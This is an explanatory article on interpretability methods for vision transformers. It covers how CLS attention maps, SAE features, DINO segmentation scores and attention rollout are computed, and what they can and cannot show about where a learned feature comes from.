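# Using attention maps to check where a vision transformer's CLS token finds a learned feature

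## What is the CLS token, and what does it mean to locate a feature?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector, and mixes those vectors over a series of layers. Many vision transformers add one extra vector, the CLS token (short for "class"), which doesn't correspond to any square. After the last layer, the classifier uses this vector as a summary of the whole image and computes a class from it.

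Researchers who study the internals of vision transformers often find a recognisable feature in the final CLS vector, such as one that signals a bird. They then want to check that the feature depends on the bird rather than on something that often appears with birds, such as sky. Many plot the CLS token's attention to each square of the image and look at whether the bright squares cover the bird. How much this can establish depends on how the CLS token gets its information and on what researchers mean by a feature's location.

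### One image through a ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from machine translation, to images with as few changes as possible. The paper's ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 86 million parameters.

Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The model cuts it into $N = 224 \cdot 224 / 16^2 = 196$ patches, a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds $16 \cdot 16 \cdot 3 = 768$ colour values, and a learned matrix $\mathbf{E}$ maps these to a vector of $D = 768$ numbers (the two sizes happen to coincide in this model). That vector is the patch token, and the model keeps one for each patch through all the layers. It then puts the CLS token at the front of the sequence and adds a learned position embedding to every token,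 because attention by itself takes no account of where a patch came from:

$$\mathbf{z}_0 = [\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}};\ \mathbf{x}_p^1\mathbf{E};\ \dots;\ \mathbf{x}_p^{196}\mathbf{E}] + \mathbf{E}_{pos}$$

The starting vector $\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}}$ is a set of trained parameters, identical for every image, so at this point the CLS token contains no information about the photograph.

The 197 vectors now pass through 12 layers, each with two steps:

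$$\mathbf{u}_\ell = \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1} + \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}))$$

$$\mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathbf{u}_\ell + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{u}_\ell))$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector. MSA is multi-head self-attention, which moves information between tokens. The MLP is a small two-layer network that processes every token separately. The terms before the plus signs are residual connections, so each step adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. After layer 12, the CLS vector is therefore its starting value plus 24 additions, 12 from attention and 12 from MLPs.

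The classifier takes only the CLS vector, $\mathbf{y} = \text{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{12}^0)$, and not the final patch tokens. In the fine-tuned model, a single linear layer turns this vector into one score per class. Using a CLS token is more a convention from language models than a necessity. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried classifying the average of the patch tokens. Their first attempt did very poorly because of the learning rate, but with a suitable one the two designs worked about equally well.

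### How attention fills the CLS token

The attention step follows the formula that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave for the original transformer. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. With these stacked into the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

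The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the key, stops the scores from growing with $d_k$. The softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Entry $A_{ij}$ is how much token $i$ attends to token $j$. The output for token $i$ is the sum of all the value vectors, with token $j$'s value vector multiplied by $A_{ij}$.

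Each layer of a ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these computations in parallel. Each computation is called a head and has its own matrices, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. The model joins the outputs of the 12 heads and multiplies them by one more matrix. With 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, the model produces 144 attention matrices per photograph, each containing 197 by 197 weights. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides such a matrix into four regions: CLS to CLS, CLS to patches, patches to CLS, and patches to patches. The CLS token's attention maps come from the CLS-to-patches region, whose 196 weights can be arranged on the 14 by 14 grid of patches.

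That strip is worth looking at because anything the final CLS vector contains about a particular image must have arrived through attention. The CLS token starts out the same for every image, and the MLP and normalisation process each token separately.

Patch tokens also attend to other tokens, so they pick up information from elsewhere in the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers. By layer 12, the token at the position of the bird's wing may contain a good deal of information about the branch, the water and the rest of the bird. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) concludes that the CLS token's attention in a single layer does not faithfully show which patches originally contributed to the prediction, because a late token no longer represents only its own patch.

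### What a learned feature is

A learned feature is a direction or unit inside the model that responds to some visual pattern. It may be a single neuron or a probe direction, which a researcher fits with labelled examples so that, say, vectors from bird images score high along it and others score low. Either kind of feature can be computed from a vector with simple arithmetic. For a direction $\mathbf{w}$ and a token's vector $\mathbf{h}$, the activation is the dot product $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}$, possibly with a constant added.

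Single neurons often respond to several unrelated patterns, which makes them hard to name. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's vectors as combinations of a few active features, drawn from a large dictionary. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, use the standard encoder:

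$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{b}_d))$$

Here $W_e$ is a learned matrix with many more rows than $\mathbf{h}$ has entries, $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $z_k$ is the activation of one SAE latent, and row $k$ of $W_e$ is its pattern detector. A decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ from $\mathbf{z}$, and training minimises $\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity so that most latents stay at zero for any given input.

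These equations don't refer to positions in the image. The vector $\mathbf{h}$ can be a patch token or the CLS token, and researchers train SAEs on both. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released separate sets of SAEs for CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions: one for the CLS token alone, one for the patch tokens and one for all tokens together. They found that the share of latents that ever become active rises with depth for the CLS token and falls for the patch tokens. They interpret this as information moving from the patches into the CLS token's global summary.

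In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained an SAE on the CLS tokens of the model described above, a ViT-B/16, using ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The SAE expands the 768 numbers into 7,680 latents and enforces sparsity directly, by keeping only the 128 largest activations for each image. For each class, they listed the 5% of latents with the highest average activation. These lists hardly overlapped, except between related classes such as breeds of cat.

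So the latents track classes closely, but Oh and colleagues left for later the question of what any single latent responds to. A latent that is active for one species of bird might respond to the beak, the plumage, or the reeds the species is usually photographed in. The class statistics fit all three explanations equally well, and looking at the image is supposed to show which one is right.

### Three meanings of "where"

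A feature of the patch tokens is easy to locate. *CFM* (2026) applies an SAE to each patch token of CLIP's last layer instead of to a pooled vector, so its activations across the patches form a heat map. Such maps can be quite sharp. *ClasSAE* (2026) trains an SAE on the patch tokens of DINOv3, which Meta trained without labels. The SAE's training gave each patch only the class of its whole image. Still, the latents assigned to each animal's class fire on that animal in a picture of a Siamese cat and a Staffordshire terrier.

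A feature of the CLS token has one activation value for the whole image, so there is no grid of activations to plot. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) point out in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* that the usual practice of displaying a feature's most active patch is impossible here, because there is no such patch. A researcher can collect the images on which the feature is strongest, but still won't know what in those images activates it.

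Asking where the feature is can then mean three things. Suppose a latent seems to respond to birds' beaks and is strongly active on a photograph of a kingfisher above a river. The beak covers two of the 196 patches.

An activation map shows which patch tokens the feature fires on, as a grid with one activation per patch. It suits a beak latent that an SAE learned from patch tokens. If the SAE learned the latent from the CLS token instead, a researcher can still apply the same row of $W_e$ to the patch tokens, since the vectors have the same length. But that SAE wasn't trained on patch tokens, so the direction may mean something else there.

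A CLS attention map lays out the attention weights from the CLS token to the patches as a grid. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) describes it as showing where the token "looks". For the kingfisher, the weights might be highest around the head. But the formula for $A$ uses queries and keys, not the beak latent, so a latent for rivers read from the same CLS vector would have the same map.

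The third question is which input patches cause the activation. Suppose the latent has an activation of 5.0. The activation falls to 0.8 when the researcher paints over the two beak patches, but stays near 5.0 when the researcher paints over an equal area of river. Then the activation depends on the beak. This dependence on a particular region is called spatial grounding, and an estimate of how much each patch contributed is called an input attribution. Attribution methods usually trace the activation back through the network instead of painting over every patch in turn.

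These questions can have different answers for the same feature. Han and colleagues describe a latent in CLIP that they named "Despair". On one image it fires most strongly at a patch of bare floor in the background, so an activation map would lead a researcher there, but the attribution points to some spilled pills elsewhere. They report that the latent fires only when the pills appear together with a frowning face. Such cases are a minority. Han and colleagues examined the first 100 latents of each layer by hand and flagged those whose most active patches did not match their causes. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. They flagged very few before layer 9, all of them latents that fire only at the CLS position. They acknowledge that the flagging was a matter of judgement, so the 14% is a rough figure.

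A feature may not have a compact location. Kim and colleagues traced one CLS latent, which they call "Green Image", back to the input and found that the evidence for it comes from green regions all over the scene. A map with a single bright spot would be wrong for this latent.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the bird that was sky

A map's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the model used, while its plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. A map that highlights the kingfisher's beak is plausible whatever the model did, but it is faithful only if the beak patches drove the activation.

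*SALVE* (2025) presents heat maps for two SAE latents of a ViT-B/16, one dominant for churches and one for English springer spaniels. The maps highlight the church building and the dog, and the paper takes this as strong evidence that the latents are meaningful and spatially localised. The maps were made for these specific latents, but a match between the highlighted region and the expected object shows only that the explanation is plausible. Showing more than that requires an intervention on the image or the model. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) is more cautious about its attention maps, which it computed for CLIP on frames from a driving simulator. The attention shifts to a barrel when one stands in the vehicle's path, but the paper treats the maps "strictly as a qualitative sanity check".

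How well a plausible attention map supports a claim also depends on how specific the claim is. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses attention maps on photographs of birds and argues that, when each image has a single labelled object, even a map that is not specific to any class gives some information about where the model focuses. That is reasonable for distinguishing the bird from the background. The map is much weaker evidence that a feature responds to beaks, because a map centred on the bird's head would fit a feature that responds to eyes equally well.

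The background matters in practice because it can lead researchers to mislabel a latent. If nearly all the birds in a collection are in flight, a latent that responds to sky will be active on nearly all of them, and researchers who inspect its top images may label it "bird". They would notice the mistake only when they saw an image of a bird on the ground.

Something similar happens with Waterbirds, a standard test that pastes photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to name the type of bird. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found that CLIP was right on 68.81% of the images overall but on only 22.43% in the worst group, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. They looked for SAE latents that were more active on one kind of background than the other, and the images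 that activated these latents most showed land and water scenery. Switching off such latents in layer 2 raised accuracy in the worst group to 24.61%. When they accepted a loss of up to four percentage points in the other groups, the best result was 36.6%, in layer 5.

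## How is a CLS attention map made, and when does it land on objects?

Making a CLS attention map takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the attention weights. The maps became popular after *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a method for training vision transformers without labels. The paper's maps show the CLS token's attention covering the main object in a photograph and falling off near its edges, although the training data didn't include object locations. The same procedure produces very different maps in other models, and sometimes in another head of the same model.

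### From a row of weights to a mask

For one photograph and a ViT-B/16, the recipe is:

1. Run the photograph through the model and save the attention matrix of every head in one layer, usually the last. This gives 12 matrices, one per head.
2. Take the CLS token's row from each matrix. It contains one weight for the CLS token itself and 196 for the patches.
3. Drop the CLS-to-CLS weight and arrange the other 196 on the 14 by 14 grid of patches.
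4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation and lay it over the picture as a heat map.
5. For a mask with hard edges, rescale the 196 weights so that they sum to one, then keep the largest ones until they add up to at least 60% of the total.

A script called *evaluate segmentation* carries out the last step separately for each head. Rescaling hides how much total attention the patches received. If one head's CLS token gives 90% of its attention to itself and another's gives 10%, the two heads can still produce identical maps.

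Enlarging the grid to the size of the image adds no information, since the model has only one weight per patch and the smooth edges come from interpolation. The DINO maps look sharp largely because Caron and colleagues used 8×8-pixel patches and 480×480-pixel images, which give a 60×60 grid of 3,600 weights. That is about 18 times as many as a ViT-B/16 has for a 224×224-pixel photograph. A copy of their plotting script, *visualize attention*, also resizes images to 480×480 by default.

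Take a toy image with nine patches and these weights, already rescaled:

$$0.30,\ 0.20,\ 0.15,\ 0.12,\ 0.10,\ 0.07,\ 0.04,\ 0.02,\ 0$$

The two largest weights add up to 0.50, which is short of 0.60. Adding the third brings the total to 0.65, so the mask keeps the first three patches. Now suppose that the object covers four patches, the ones with weights 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.07. The usual way to compare the mask $M$ with the object $O$ is the Jaccard score, also called intersection over union:

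$$J(M, O) = \frac{|M \cap O|}{|M \cup O|} = \frac{2}{5} = 0.40$$

Two patches are in both sets, and five are in at least one. The score is lower than the 67% of attention on the object might suggest. The mask leaves out two object patches because their weights are small and includes a background patch because its weight is large.

The threshold matters a good deal. Researchers also use other cut-offs, such as 80% of the attention or every patch whose weight is above the average. The second of these is the rule that Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, apply. On the toy image, the three rules give:

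| Rule | Patches kept | Of these, on the object | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the attention | 3 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 80% of the attention | 5 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Weight above the average | 4 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The map is the same in every row. The 60% rule also returns a mask when the token attends to all patches equally. With nine equal weights, the rule would keep six patches, chosen arbitrarily.

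### The DINO experiment

DINO uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Both receive random crops of the same photograph and compute their outputs from the CLS token, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The training uses no class labels or object outlines.

It isn't obvious why this should lead the token to attend to objects. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) retrained many variants of DINO and found that matching two large crops of the same photograph was enough to give the patch tokens most of their semantic structure. But they measured the patch tokens rather than the CLS token's attention, so their finding is at most part of an explanation.

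Caron and colleagues tested the maps on the validation images of PASCAL VOC12, a collection of photographs with outlines of the objects in them. They applied the 60% rule to ViT-S models, which have 12 layers like the ViT-B but only 6 heads per layer. The table gives the Jaccard scores, multiplied by 100:

| How the model learned | Patches of 16 by 16 pixels (ViT-S/16) | Patches of 8 by 8 pixels (ViT-S/8) |
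|---|---|---|
| Not at all (random weights) | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| From class labels | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| With DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |

The untrained networks are the right baseline, but their 22 points may not reflect any ability to find objects, since a mask covering a random 60% of the image would score about 21 on an object that fills a quarter of it. Training with labels adds only 5.3 points to this baseline for the ViT-S/16 and 1.9 for the ViT-S/8, while DINO adds about 23 for each.

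A mask that scores 45.9 is still far from a clean outline. If it were exactly as large as the object, it would cover about 63% of the object, and the other 37% of the mask would fall on the background. Caron and colleagues point out that the maps are smooth and were not optimised to produce masks.

Nor is the effect special to DINO. Three other methods that train without labels did slightly better on the ViT-S/16: MoCo-v2 scored 46.3, SwAV 46.8 and BYOL 47.8. (The appendix that lists these scores gives the threshold as 80%, but it repeats the 22.0, 27.3 and 45.9 that the main text reports for 60%, so one of the two thresholds is probably a slip.)

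The pictures that accompany these scores show each model's best head. This is a fair way to compare two models, since both get the same advantage, but it makes a typical map look better than it is. For example, if the six heads of a ViT-S score 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 55 on a photograph, their average is 30, but the reader sees only the head that scored 55. Choosing the best head also requires already knowing where the object is.

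The selection matters more when a researcher wants to check a learned feature. A ViT-B/16 produces 144 CLS attention maps per photograph. A researcher who expects a latent to respond to a kingfisher's beak can probably find one map that is bright around the beak and another that is bright on the river. The CLS token receives the outputs of all the heads, so information about the bird could have reached it through any of them, not just the one with the best-looking map.

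### Training method and layer

In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) made the same maps for six ViT-B/16 models trained in different ways. One model learned from ImageNet labels, and CLIP learned from captions. DINO and MoCo-v3 learned by matching different views of the same image. MAE and BEiT learned by filling in missing patches. For every head in every layer, Walmer and colleagues averaged the CLS attention map over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of 50 classes.

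The models differ most in the later layers. The average maps of DINO and MoCo have a soft blob in the centre. The maps of MAE and BEiT are more varied, probably because these models have to reconstruct every part of the image. From the middle layers onwards, the maps of the supervised model and CLIP develop what Walmer and colleagues call sparse repeating patterns, in which a few isolated patches receive strong attention and the same patches recur across heads and layers. The patterns also appear in the maps of individual photographs, where the bright positions vary between photographs but have no visible connection with the object. Some other models also have bright patches on empty background.

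So a researcher who applies the DINO recipe to the last layer of an ordinary supervised ViT-B/16 will often get a scatter of dots, but this doesn't mean the model has failed to find the bird. Walmer and colleagues also measured how well attention masks overlapped the outlines in PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with labelled object parts, using the 60% rule and the best head in each layer. In all six models, the overlap levelled off around layers 3 to 6. It then dropped in the supervised model and CLIP around the middle of the network, where the sparse patterns appear. Before that point, these two models were much closer to the others. Attention in a supervised model can therefore separate the object from the background quite early, and a plot of the last layer alone would miss this.

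Walmer and colleagues suggest that the later layers of these models no longer parse the scene and instead compute the final answer. Their wider comparison complicates this hypothesis, because the sparse patterns are weaker in models with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. CLIP's ViT-B/32 has mostly centred blobs, much like DINO's, although it was trained on captions in the same way as the ViT-B/16. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the sparse patterns may be a sign of overfitting.

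Architecture also affects whether CLS attention maps land on objects, and supervised training by itself doesn't rule out object-shaped maps. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023) studied CRATE, a relative of the vision transformer in which each attention head uses one matrix for its queries, keys and values instead of three. After ordinary training on labeled classification, its CLS attention maps covered objects fairly well. On PASCAL VOC12, the small CRATE model with 8-pixel patches scored 23.9, against 14.1 for a supervised ViT-S/8 and 27.0 for a DINO ViT-S/8. Replacing only the supervised ViT's attention step with CRATE's raised its score to 22.0.

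An overlap score from one paper can't serve as a benchmark for a map made with another paper's procedure. Yu and colleagues report 27.0 for DINO with a ViT-S/8, while Caron and colleagues report 44.7 for the same kind of model on the same collection of photographs. The supervised ViT-S/8 scores 14.1 in one paper and 23.7 in the other. DINO scores higher than the supervised model in both papers.

### Differences between heads

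Even within the last layer of a DINO model, different heads attend to different objects or parts. When Caron and colleagues displayed several heads side by side, the regions they attended to included a small flag in one photograph and some partly hidden bushes in another. Yu and colleagues picked out four heads of CRATE by hand and found that they tended to highlight legs, bodies, faces and ears across photographs of different animals. Because those four were hand-picked, we can't tell from them how common such heads are.

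Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* that CLS attention maps are too noisy for finding objects, because the CLS token has to summarise the whole image. Their method, Object-DINO, therefore ignores the CLS row and compares the patches with one another.

For each head, the method compares the patches' queries with one another using dot products and a softmax, which gives a map of which patches are similar. It does the same for the keys and the values, then averages the three maps. It then groups all the model's heads into five clusters by their averaged maps. The cluster with the most last-layer heads counts as the object-centric one, because earlier work had found the clearest object information in the last layer.

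Rawlekar and colleagues applied this to DINOv3, a later model in the DINO family, using 4,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO collection. Of the 12 heads in the last layer, 4 often fell outside the object-centric cluster. In an example photograph of a man, two of these heads miss parts of him and the other two include a large part of the background. Many heads in layers 8 to 10 regularly fell inside the cluster. They number the last layer 11, so these are the three layers just before it. In the study by Walmer and colleagues, by contrast, overlap levelled off in the early layers.

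Object-DINO's head selection was tested in TokenCut, which separates an image into object and background and draws a box around the object. A result counts as correct if this box overlaps a real object's box with a Jaccard score above 0.5. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the original TokenCut was correct on 26.0% of images. Using only the selected heads of the last layer raised this to 27.5%, and using the selected heads of all layers raised it to 30.8%, so most of the gain came from adding the earlier layers. The 1.5-point gain from the last layer is also harder to attribute to head selection alone, because the original TokenCut compares only keys, whereas Object-DINO also uses queries and values.

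This evidence bears only indirectly on CLS attention maps, because a head's patch tokens can group neatly into bird and background while its CLS token attends to something else. The definition of "object-centric" also depends on the last layer, since a majority of that layer's heads picks the winning cluster. Still, the study gives a good reason not to treat the average of all the last layer's heads as the model's map of the object. It also gives a reason to look at more than one layer, either map by map or with a method that combines layers, such as attention rollout.

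### The middle of the photograph

DINO's attention maps show centred blobs when averaged over 5,000 photographs. A head may attend to the object, which photographers usually put in the middle, or it may attend to the middle whatever is there. Either would produce a centred blob in the average.

Walmer and colleagues favour the explanation from photography, and their single-image maps support it, because DINO's attention in them tends to match the object's shape. Nozawa and colleagues give some reason for caution. They trained a ViT-L/16, a larger model with 16 heads per layer, on ImageNet with DINOv2, the successor to DINO. They also added registers, extra tokens without image content that help keep stray bright patches out of the maps. Its heads' average maps again concentrate around the centre. In a photograph of several donuts in front of a box, every head attends at least partly to the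 box. Nozawa and colleagues suspect this is because part of the box is visible in the middle of the picture.

Centring can also inflate overlap scores. Suppose an object fills 6 by 6 patches in the middle of a 14 by 14 grid. A fixed central square of 8 by 8 patches contains the whole object and scores 36/64, or about 56%, without using the photograph. Objects in real collections are not all centred this neatly, but a fixed central mask is still a useful baseline for any set of photographs. A researcher with a single photograph can recrop it so that the kingfisher sits near a corner and see whether the bright region moves with the bird.

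Nozawa and colleagues had to change the training to get heads that cover different places. They added two terms to the training loss, both based on a random box in each photograph. For the first term, the teacher receives only the contents of the box, while the student receives the whole photograph but uses only the five heads in its last layer that attend most to the box. The student must still match the teacher's output. For the second term, the teacher receives the photograph with the box masked out, and the student uses the five heads that attend most to the rest of the photograph.

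With both terms, different heads favoured different parts of the image. Nozawa and colleagues measured the spread of attention by its entropy, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even attention. The average entropy per head fell from 0.88 to 0.75. On a grid of 196 patches, this is roughly like going from even attention over 106 patches to even attention over 52. The entropy of the average over all heads barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.92, so the heads together still covered most of the image.

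The figure for the unmodified model is useful when reading any such map, because a head whose attention is about as spread out as an even distribution over half the image can still look sharply focused once the plotting software stretches its colours from the smallest weight to the largest. Nozawa and colleagues say that ordinary DINOv2 heads specialise by content, with different heads attending to different things in a picture, and that heads which specialise by position appeared only with the additional training terms. So there is little reason to assign a region such as "upper left" to a head in an ordinary model and use it to locate a feature.

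### What an overlap score measures

An overlap score measures how well a threshold on the attention weights separates the labelled objects from everything else. A high or low score doesn't reliably indicate whether the final CLS vector contains good information about the object, as several cases in the same studies show.

A model can classify images well even when its CLS attention maps don't pick out objects. Caron and colleagues found that a supervised ViT-S classified 79.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 77.0% for a linear classifier on DINO's features, although the supervised model's attention masks were barely better than an untrained network's. Walmer and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared layers. They classified images by comparing their CLS vectors with those of labelled examples. The supervised ViT-B/16 did best in layer 12, where its attention maps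 are mostly scattered dots. Its accuracy there was 83.8%, the highest of the six models, while DINO reached 76.1%.

The comparison slightly favours the supervised model over DINO, because the supervised model had learned from labels for the same classes. But Nozawa and colleagues found a similar pattern in results that don't depend on labels in training. Their two additional loss terms raised the overlap on ImageNet photographs from 63.7 to 67.3, while accuracy in a similar nearest-neighbour test fell from 81.7% to 80.3%. The unmodified ViT-B/16 also had better attention masks than the larger ViT-L/16, at 68.3 against 63.7, but the larger model did better when they trained a linear classifier to label the regions of an image from its features.

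A scattered map is therefore weak evidence against a feature. If a researcher finds a bird latent in a supervised ViT-B/16 and the last layer's attention misses the kingfisher in the image, the latent may still depend on the kingfisher. Information about the bird may have reached the CLS token in an earlier layer, or it may have moved into other patch tokens before reaching the CLS token.

A map that covers the object well supports only a broad conclusion, because the benchmarks score whole objects. Suppose the kingfisher covers 30 patches and the mask matches them exactly. The mask scores 1.0 against the bird's outline but 2/30, or 0.07, against the two patches of the beak. A river latent read from the same CLS vector would get the same mask, which covers only the bird.

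## How does attention rollout trace attention through the layers?

By the last layer of a ViT-B/16, each patch token has taken in information from the others over eleven layers. If the CLS token gives a weight of 0.3 to the token at a river patch, some of the information it receives may have come from the kingfisher. Attention rollout estimates how much of the CLS token's attention goes back to each original patch by combining the attention matrices of all the layers.

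### From one layer to all of them

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout for language models. They treat the network as a graph, with a point for each token in each layer and a line from each point to every point in the layer below. The attention weight on a line stands for the share of information that passes along it. If the CLS token gives 0.7 of its attention to a patch token, which gave 0.8 of its attention to a second patch one layer earlier, the route from the second patch to the CLS token carries a share of $0.7 \cdot 0.8 = 0.56$. Adding up the shares from all the routes between a patch and the CLS token gives the patch's total share. Multiplying the attention matrices computes this total for every pair of tokens at once.

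The graph also needs the residual connections, which carry each token's vector up to the next layer. Abnar and Zuidema write one layer as $V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell + A V_\ell = (A + I)V_\ell$, where the rows of $V_\ell$ are the tokens' vectors and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each row of $A$ sums to one, so each row of $A + I$ sums to two, and they divide by two to get shares again. With $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ for the average of all the heads' attention matrices in layer $\ell$, the method is:

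$$\tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{(L)}\tilde{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\tilde{A}^{(1)}$$

The result is the CLS token's row of $R$. For a ViT-B/16, this row contains 197 numbers that sum to one, and the 196 that belong to patches form the map. Some implementations leave out the factor of 0.5, which doubles every entry at each layer but makes no difference once the map is rescaled.

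This rollout method needs a CLS token and attention that can reach the whole image. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses rollout for a ViT but not for Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows and classifies images from the average of its final tokens.

### A two-layer example

Take a model with one CLS token, two patches and these attention weights in layer 1:

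| Attending token | to CLS | to p1 | to p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| p1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| p2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In layer 2, the CLS token's weights are $[0.2, 0.1, 0.7]$, so an ordinary CLS attention map of this last layer shows 0.7 for p2 and only 0.1 for p1. But in layer 1, 80% of p2's attention was on p1, so much of what the CLS token takes from p2 may have come from p1.

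Mixing in the identity turns the layer 1 rows into $[0.6, 0.3, 0.1]$, $[0.05, 0.75, 0.2]$ and $[0.05, 0.4, 0.55]$, and the CLS row of layer 2 into $[0.6, 0.05, 0.35]$. The CLS row of the product is then:

$$0.6\,[0.6, 0.3, 0.1] + 0.05\,[0.05, 0.75, 0.2] + 0.35\,[0.05, 0.4, 0.55] = [0.380, 0.3575, 0.2625]$$

Rollout gives p1 more weight than p2 (0.3575 compared with 0.2625). About half of p1's share (0.18) reached the CLS token directly in layer 1 and stayed there through the residual connection. Another 0.14 came through p2. The remaining 0.380 of the total weight belongs to the CLS token's starting vector, which is the same for every image, so a map of the image leaves it out.

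Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so its value is the smallest weight along it instead of the product. A standard algorithm finds the largest total flow between the CLS token and each input token without exceeding the capacity of any pipe that several routes share. In the example, the flow is $0.3 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.70$ for p1 and $0.1 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.50$ for p2, so p1 ranks above p2, as it does with rollout.

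Flow takes much more computation than rollout. With $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema say the computation grows with $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow. For 12 layers and 197 tokens, $d^2n^4$ is about 466,000 times $dn^2$. That may be why flow is rare in work on images. *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, a code repository for such maps, implements rollout but lists flow as work in progress.

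### The original test

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small language model with six layers and eight heads per layer. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and uses a CLS token to predict, with 96% accuracy, whether the upcoming verb is singular or plural. The task is convenient because the correct answer depends on a known word, here "key".

To measure how much each word mattered, they replaced the words one at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer moved. They then computed the rank correlation between these blanking scores and the attention scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences:

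| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the final layer, rollout and flow match the blanking scores far better than raw attention does. The results vary a lot between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.39 for raw attention, 0.24 for rollout and 0.22 for flow.

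On this task, raw attention in layer 1 does almost as well as rollout over all six layers. This fits the idea behind rollout, since tokens in layer 1 still represent their own words.

The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in layer 1 is odd, because rollout differs from raw attention in that layer only by the identity matrix, which halves all the CLS token's weights on the words and so can't change their order. The ranking most likely included the CLS token's own entry, which the identity matrix makes much larger. If so, part of the gap between the methods in other layers may also come from this entry, which image maps leave out.

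The advantage is smaller by another measure. Abnar and Zuidema also compared the final-layer scores with input gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each word. The correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. When they tested DistilBERT, a larger pretrained language model, on the sentiment of 100 sentences, the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. The standard deviation between sentences was about 0.2, so differences this small could be due to chance. A correlation of 0.13 also means that rollout gave almost no information about which words had large gradients.

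The original evidence shows that rollout can help a great deal in a small model on a simple task, but not that it carries over to other models. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because of the method's simplifying assumptions. Later work has tested rollout on image models by removing patches, which is the kind of evidence a researcher with a kingfisher image needs.

### What the formula assumes

*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes rollout as a simplified model that keeps the attention, represents residual connections as identity matrices and ignores everything else. Each part of this simplification can change the map.

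**Equal weight for the residual connection.** The weights of 0.5 would be right if a token's existing vector and the vector that attention adds to it always counted equally. In the two-layer example, the choice of weight decides which patch comes out on top:

| Weight of the residual connection | CLS | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
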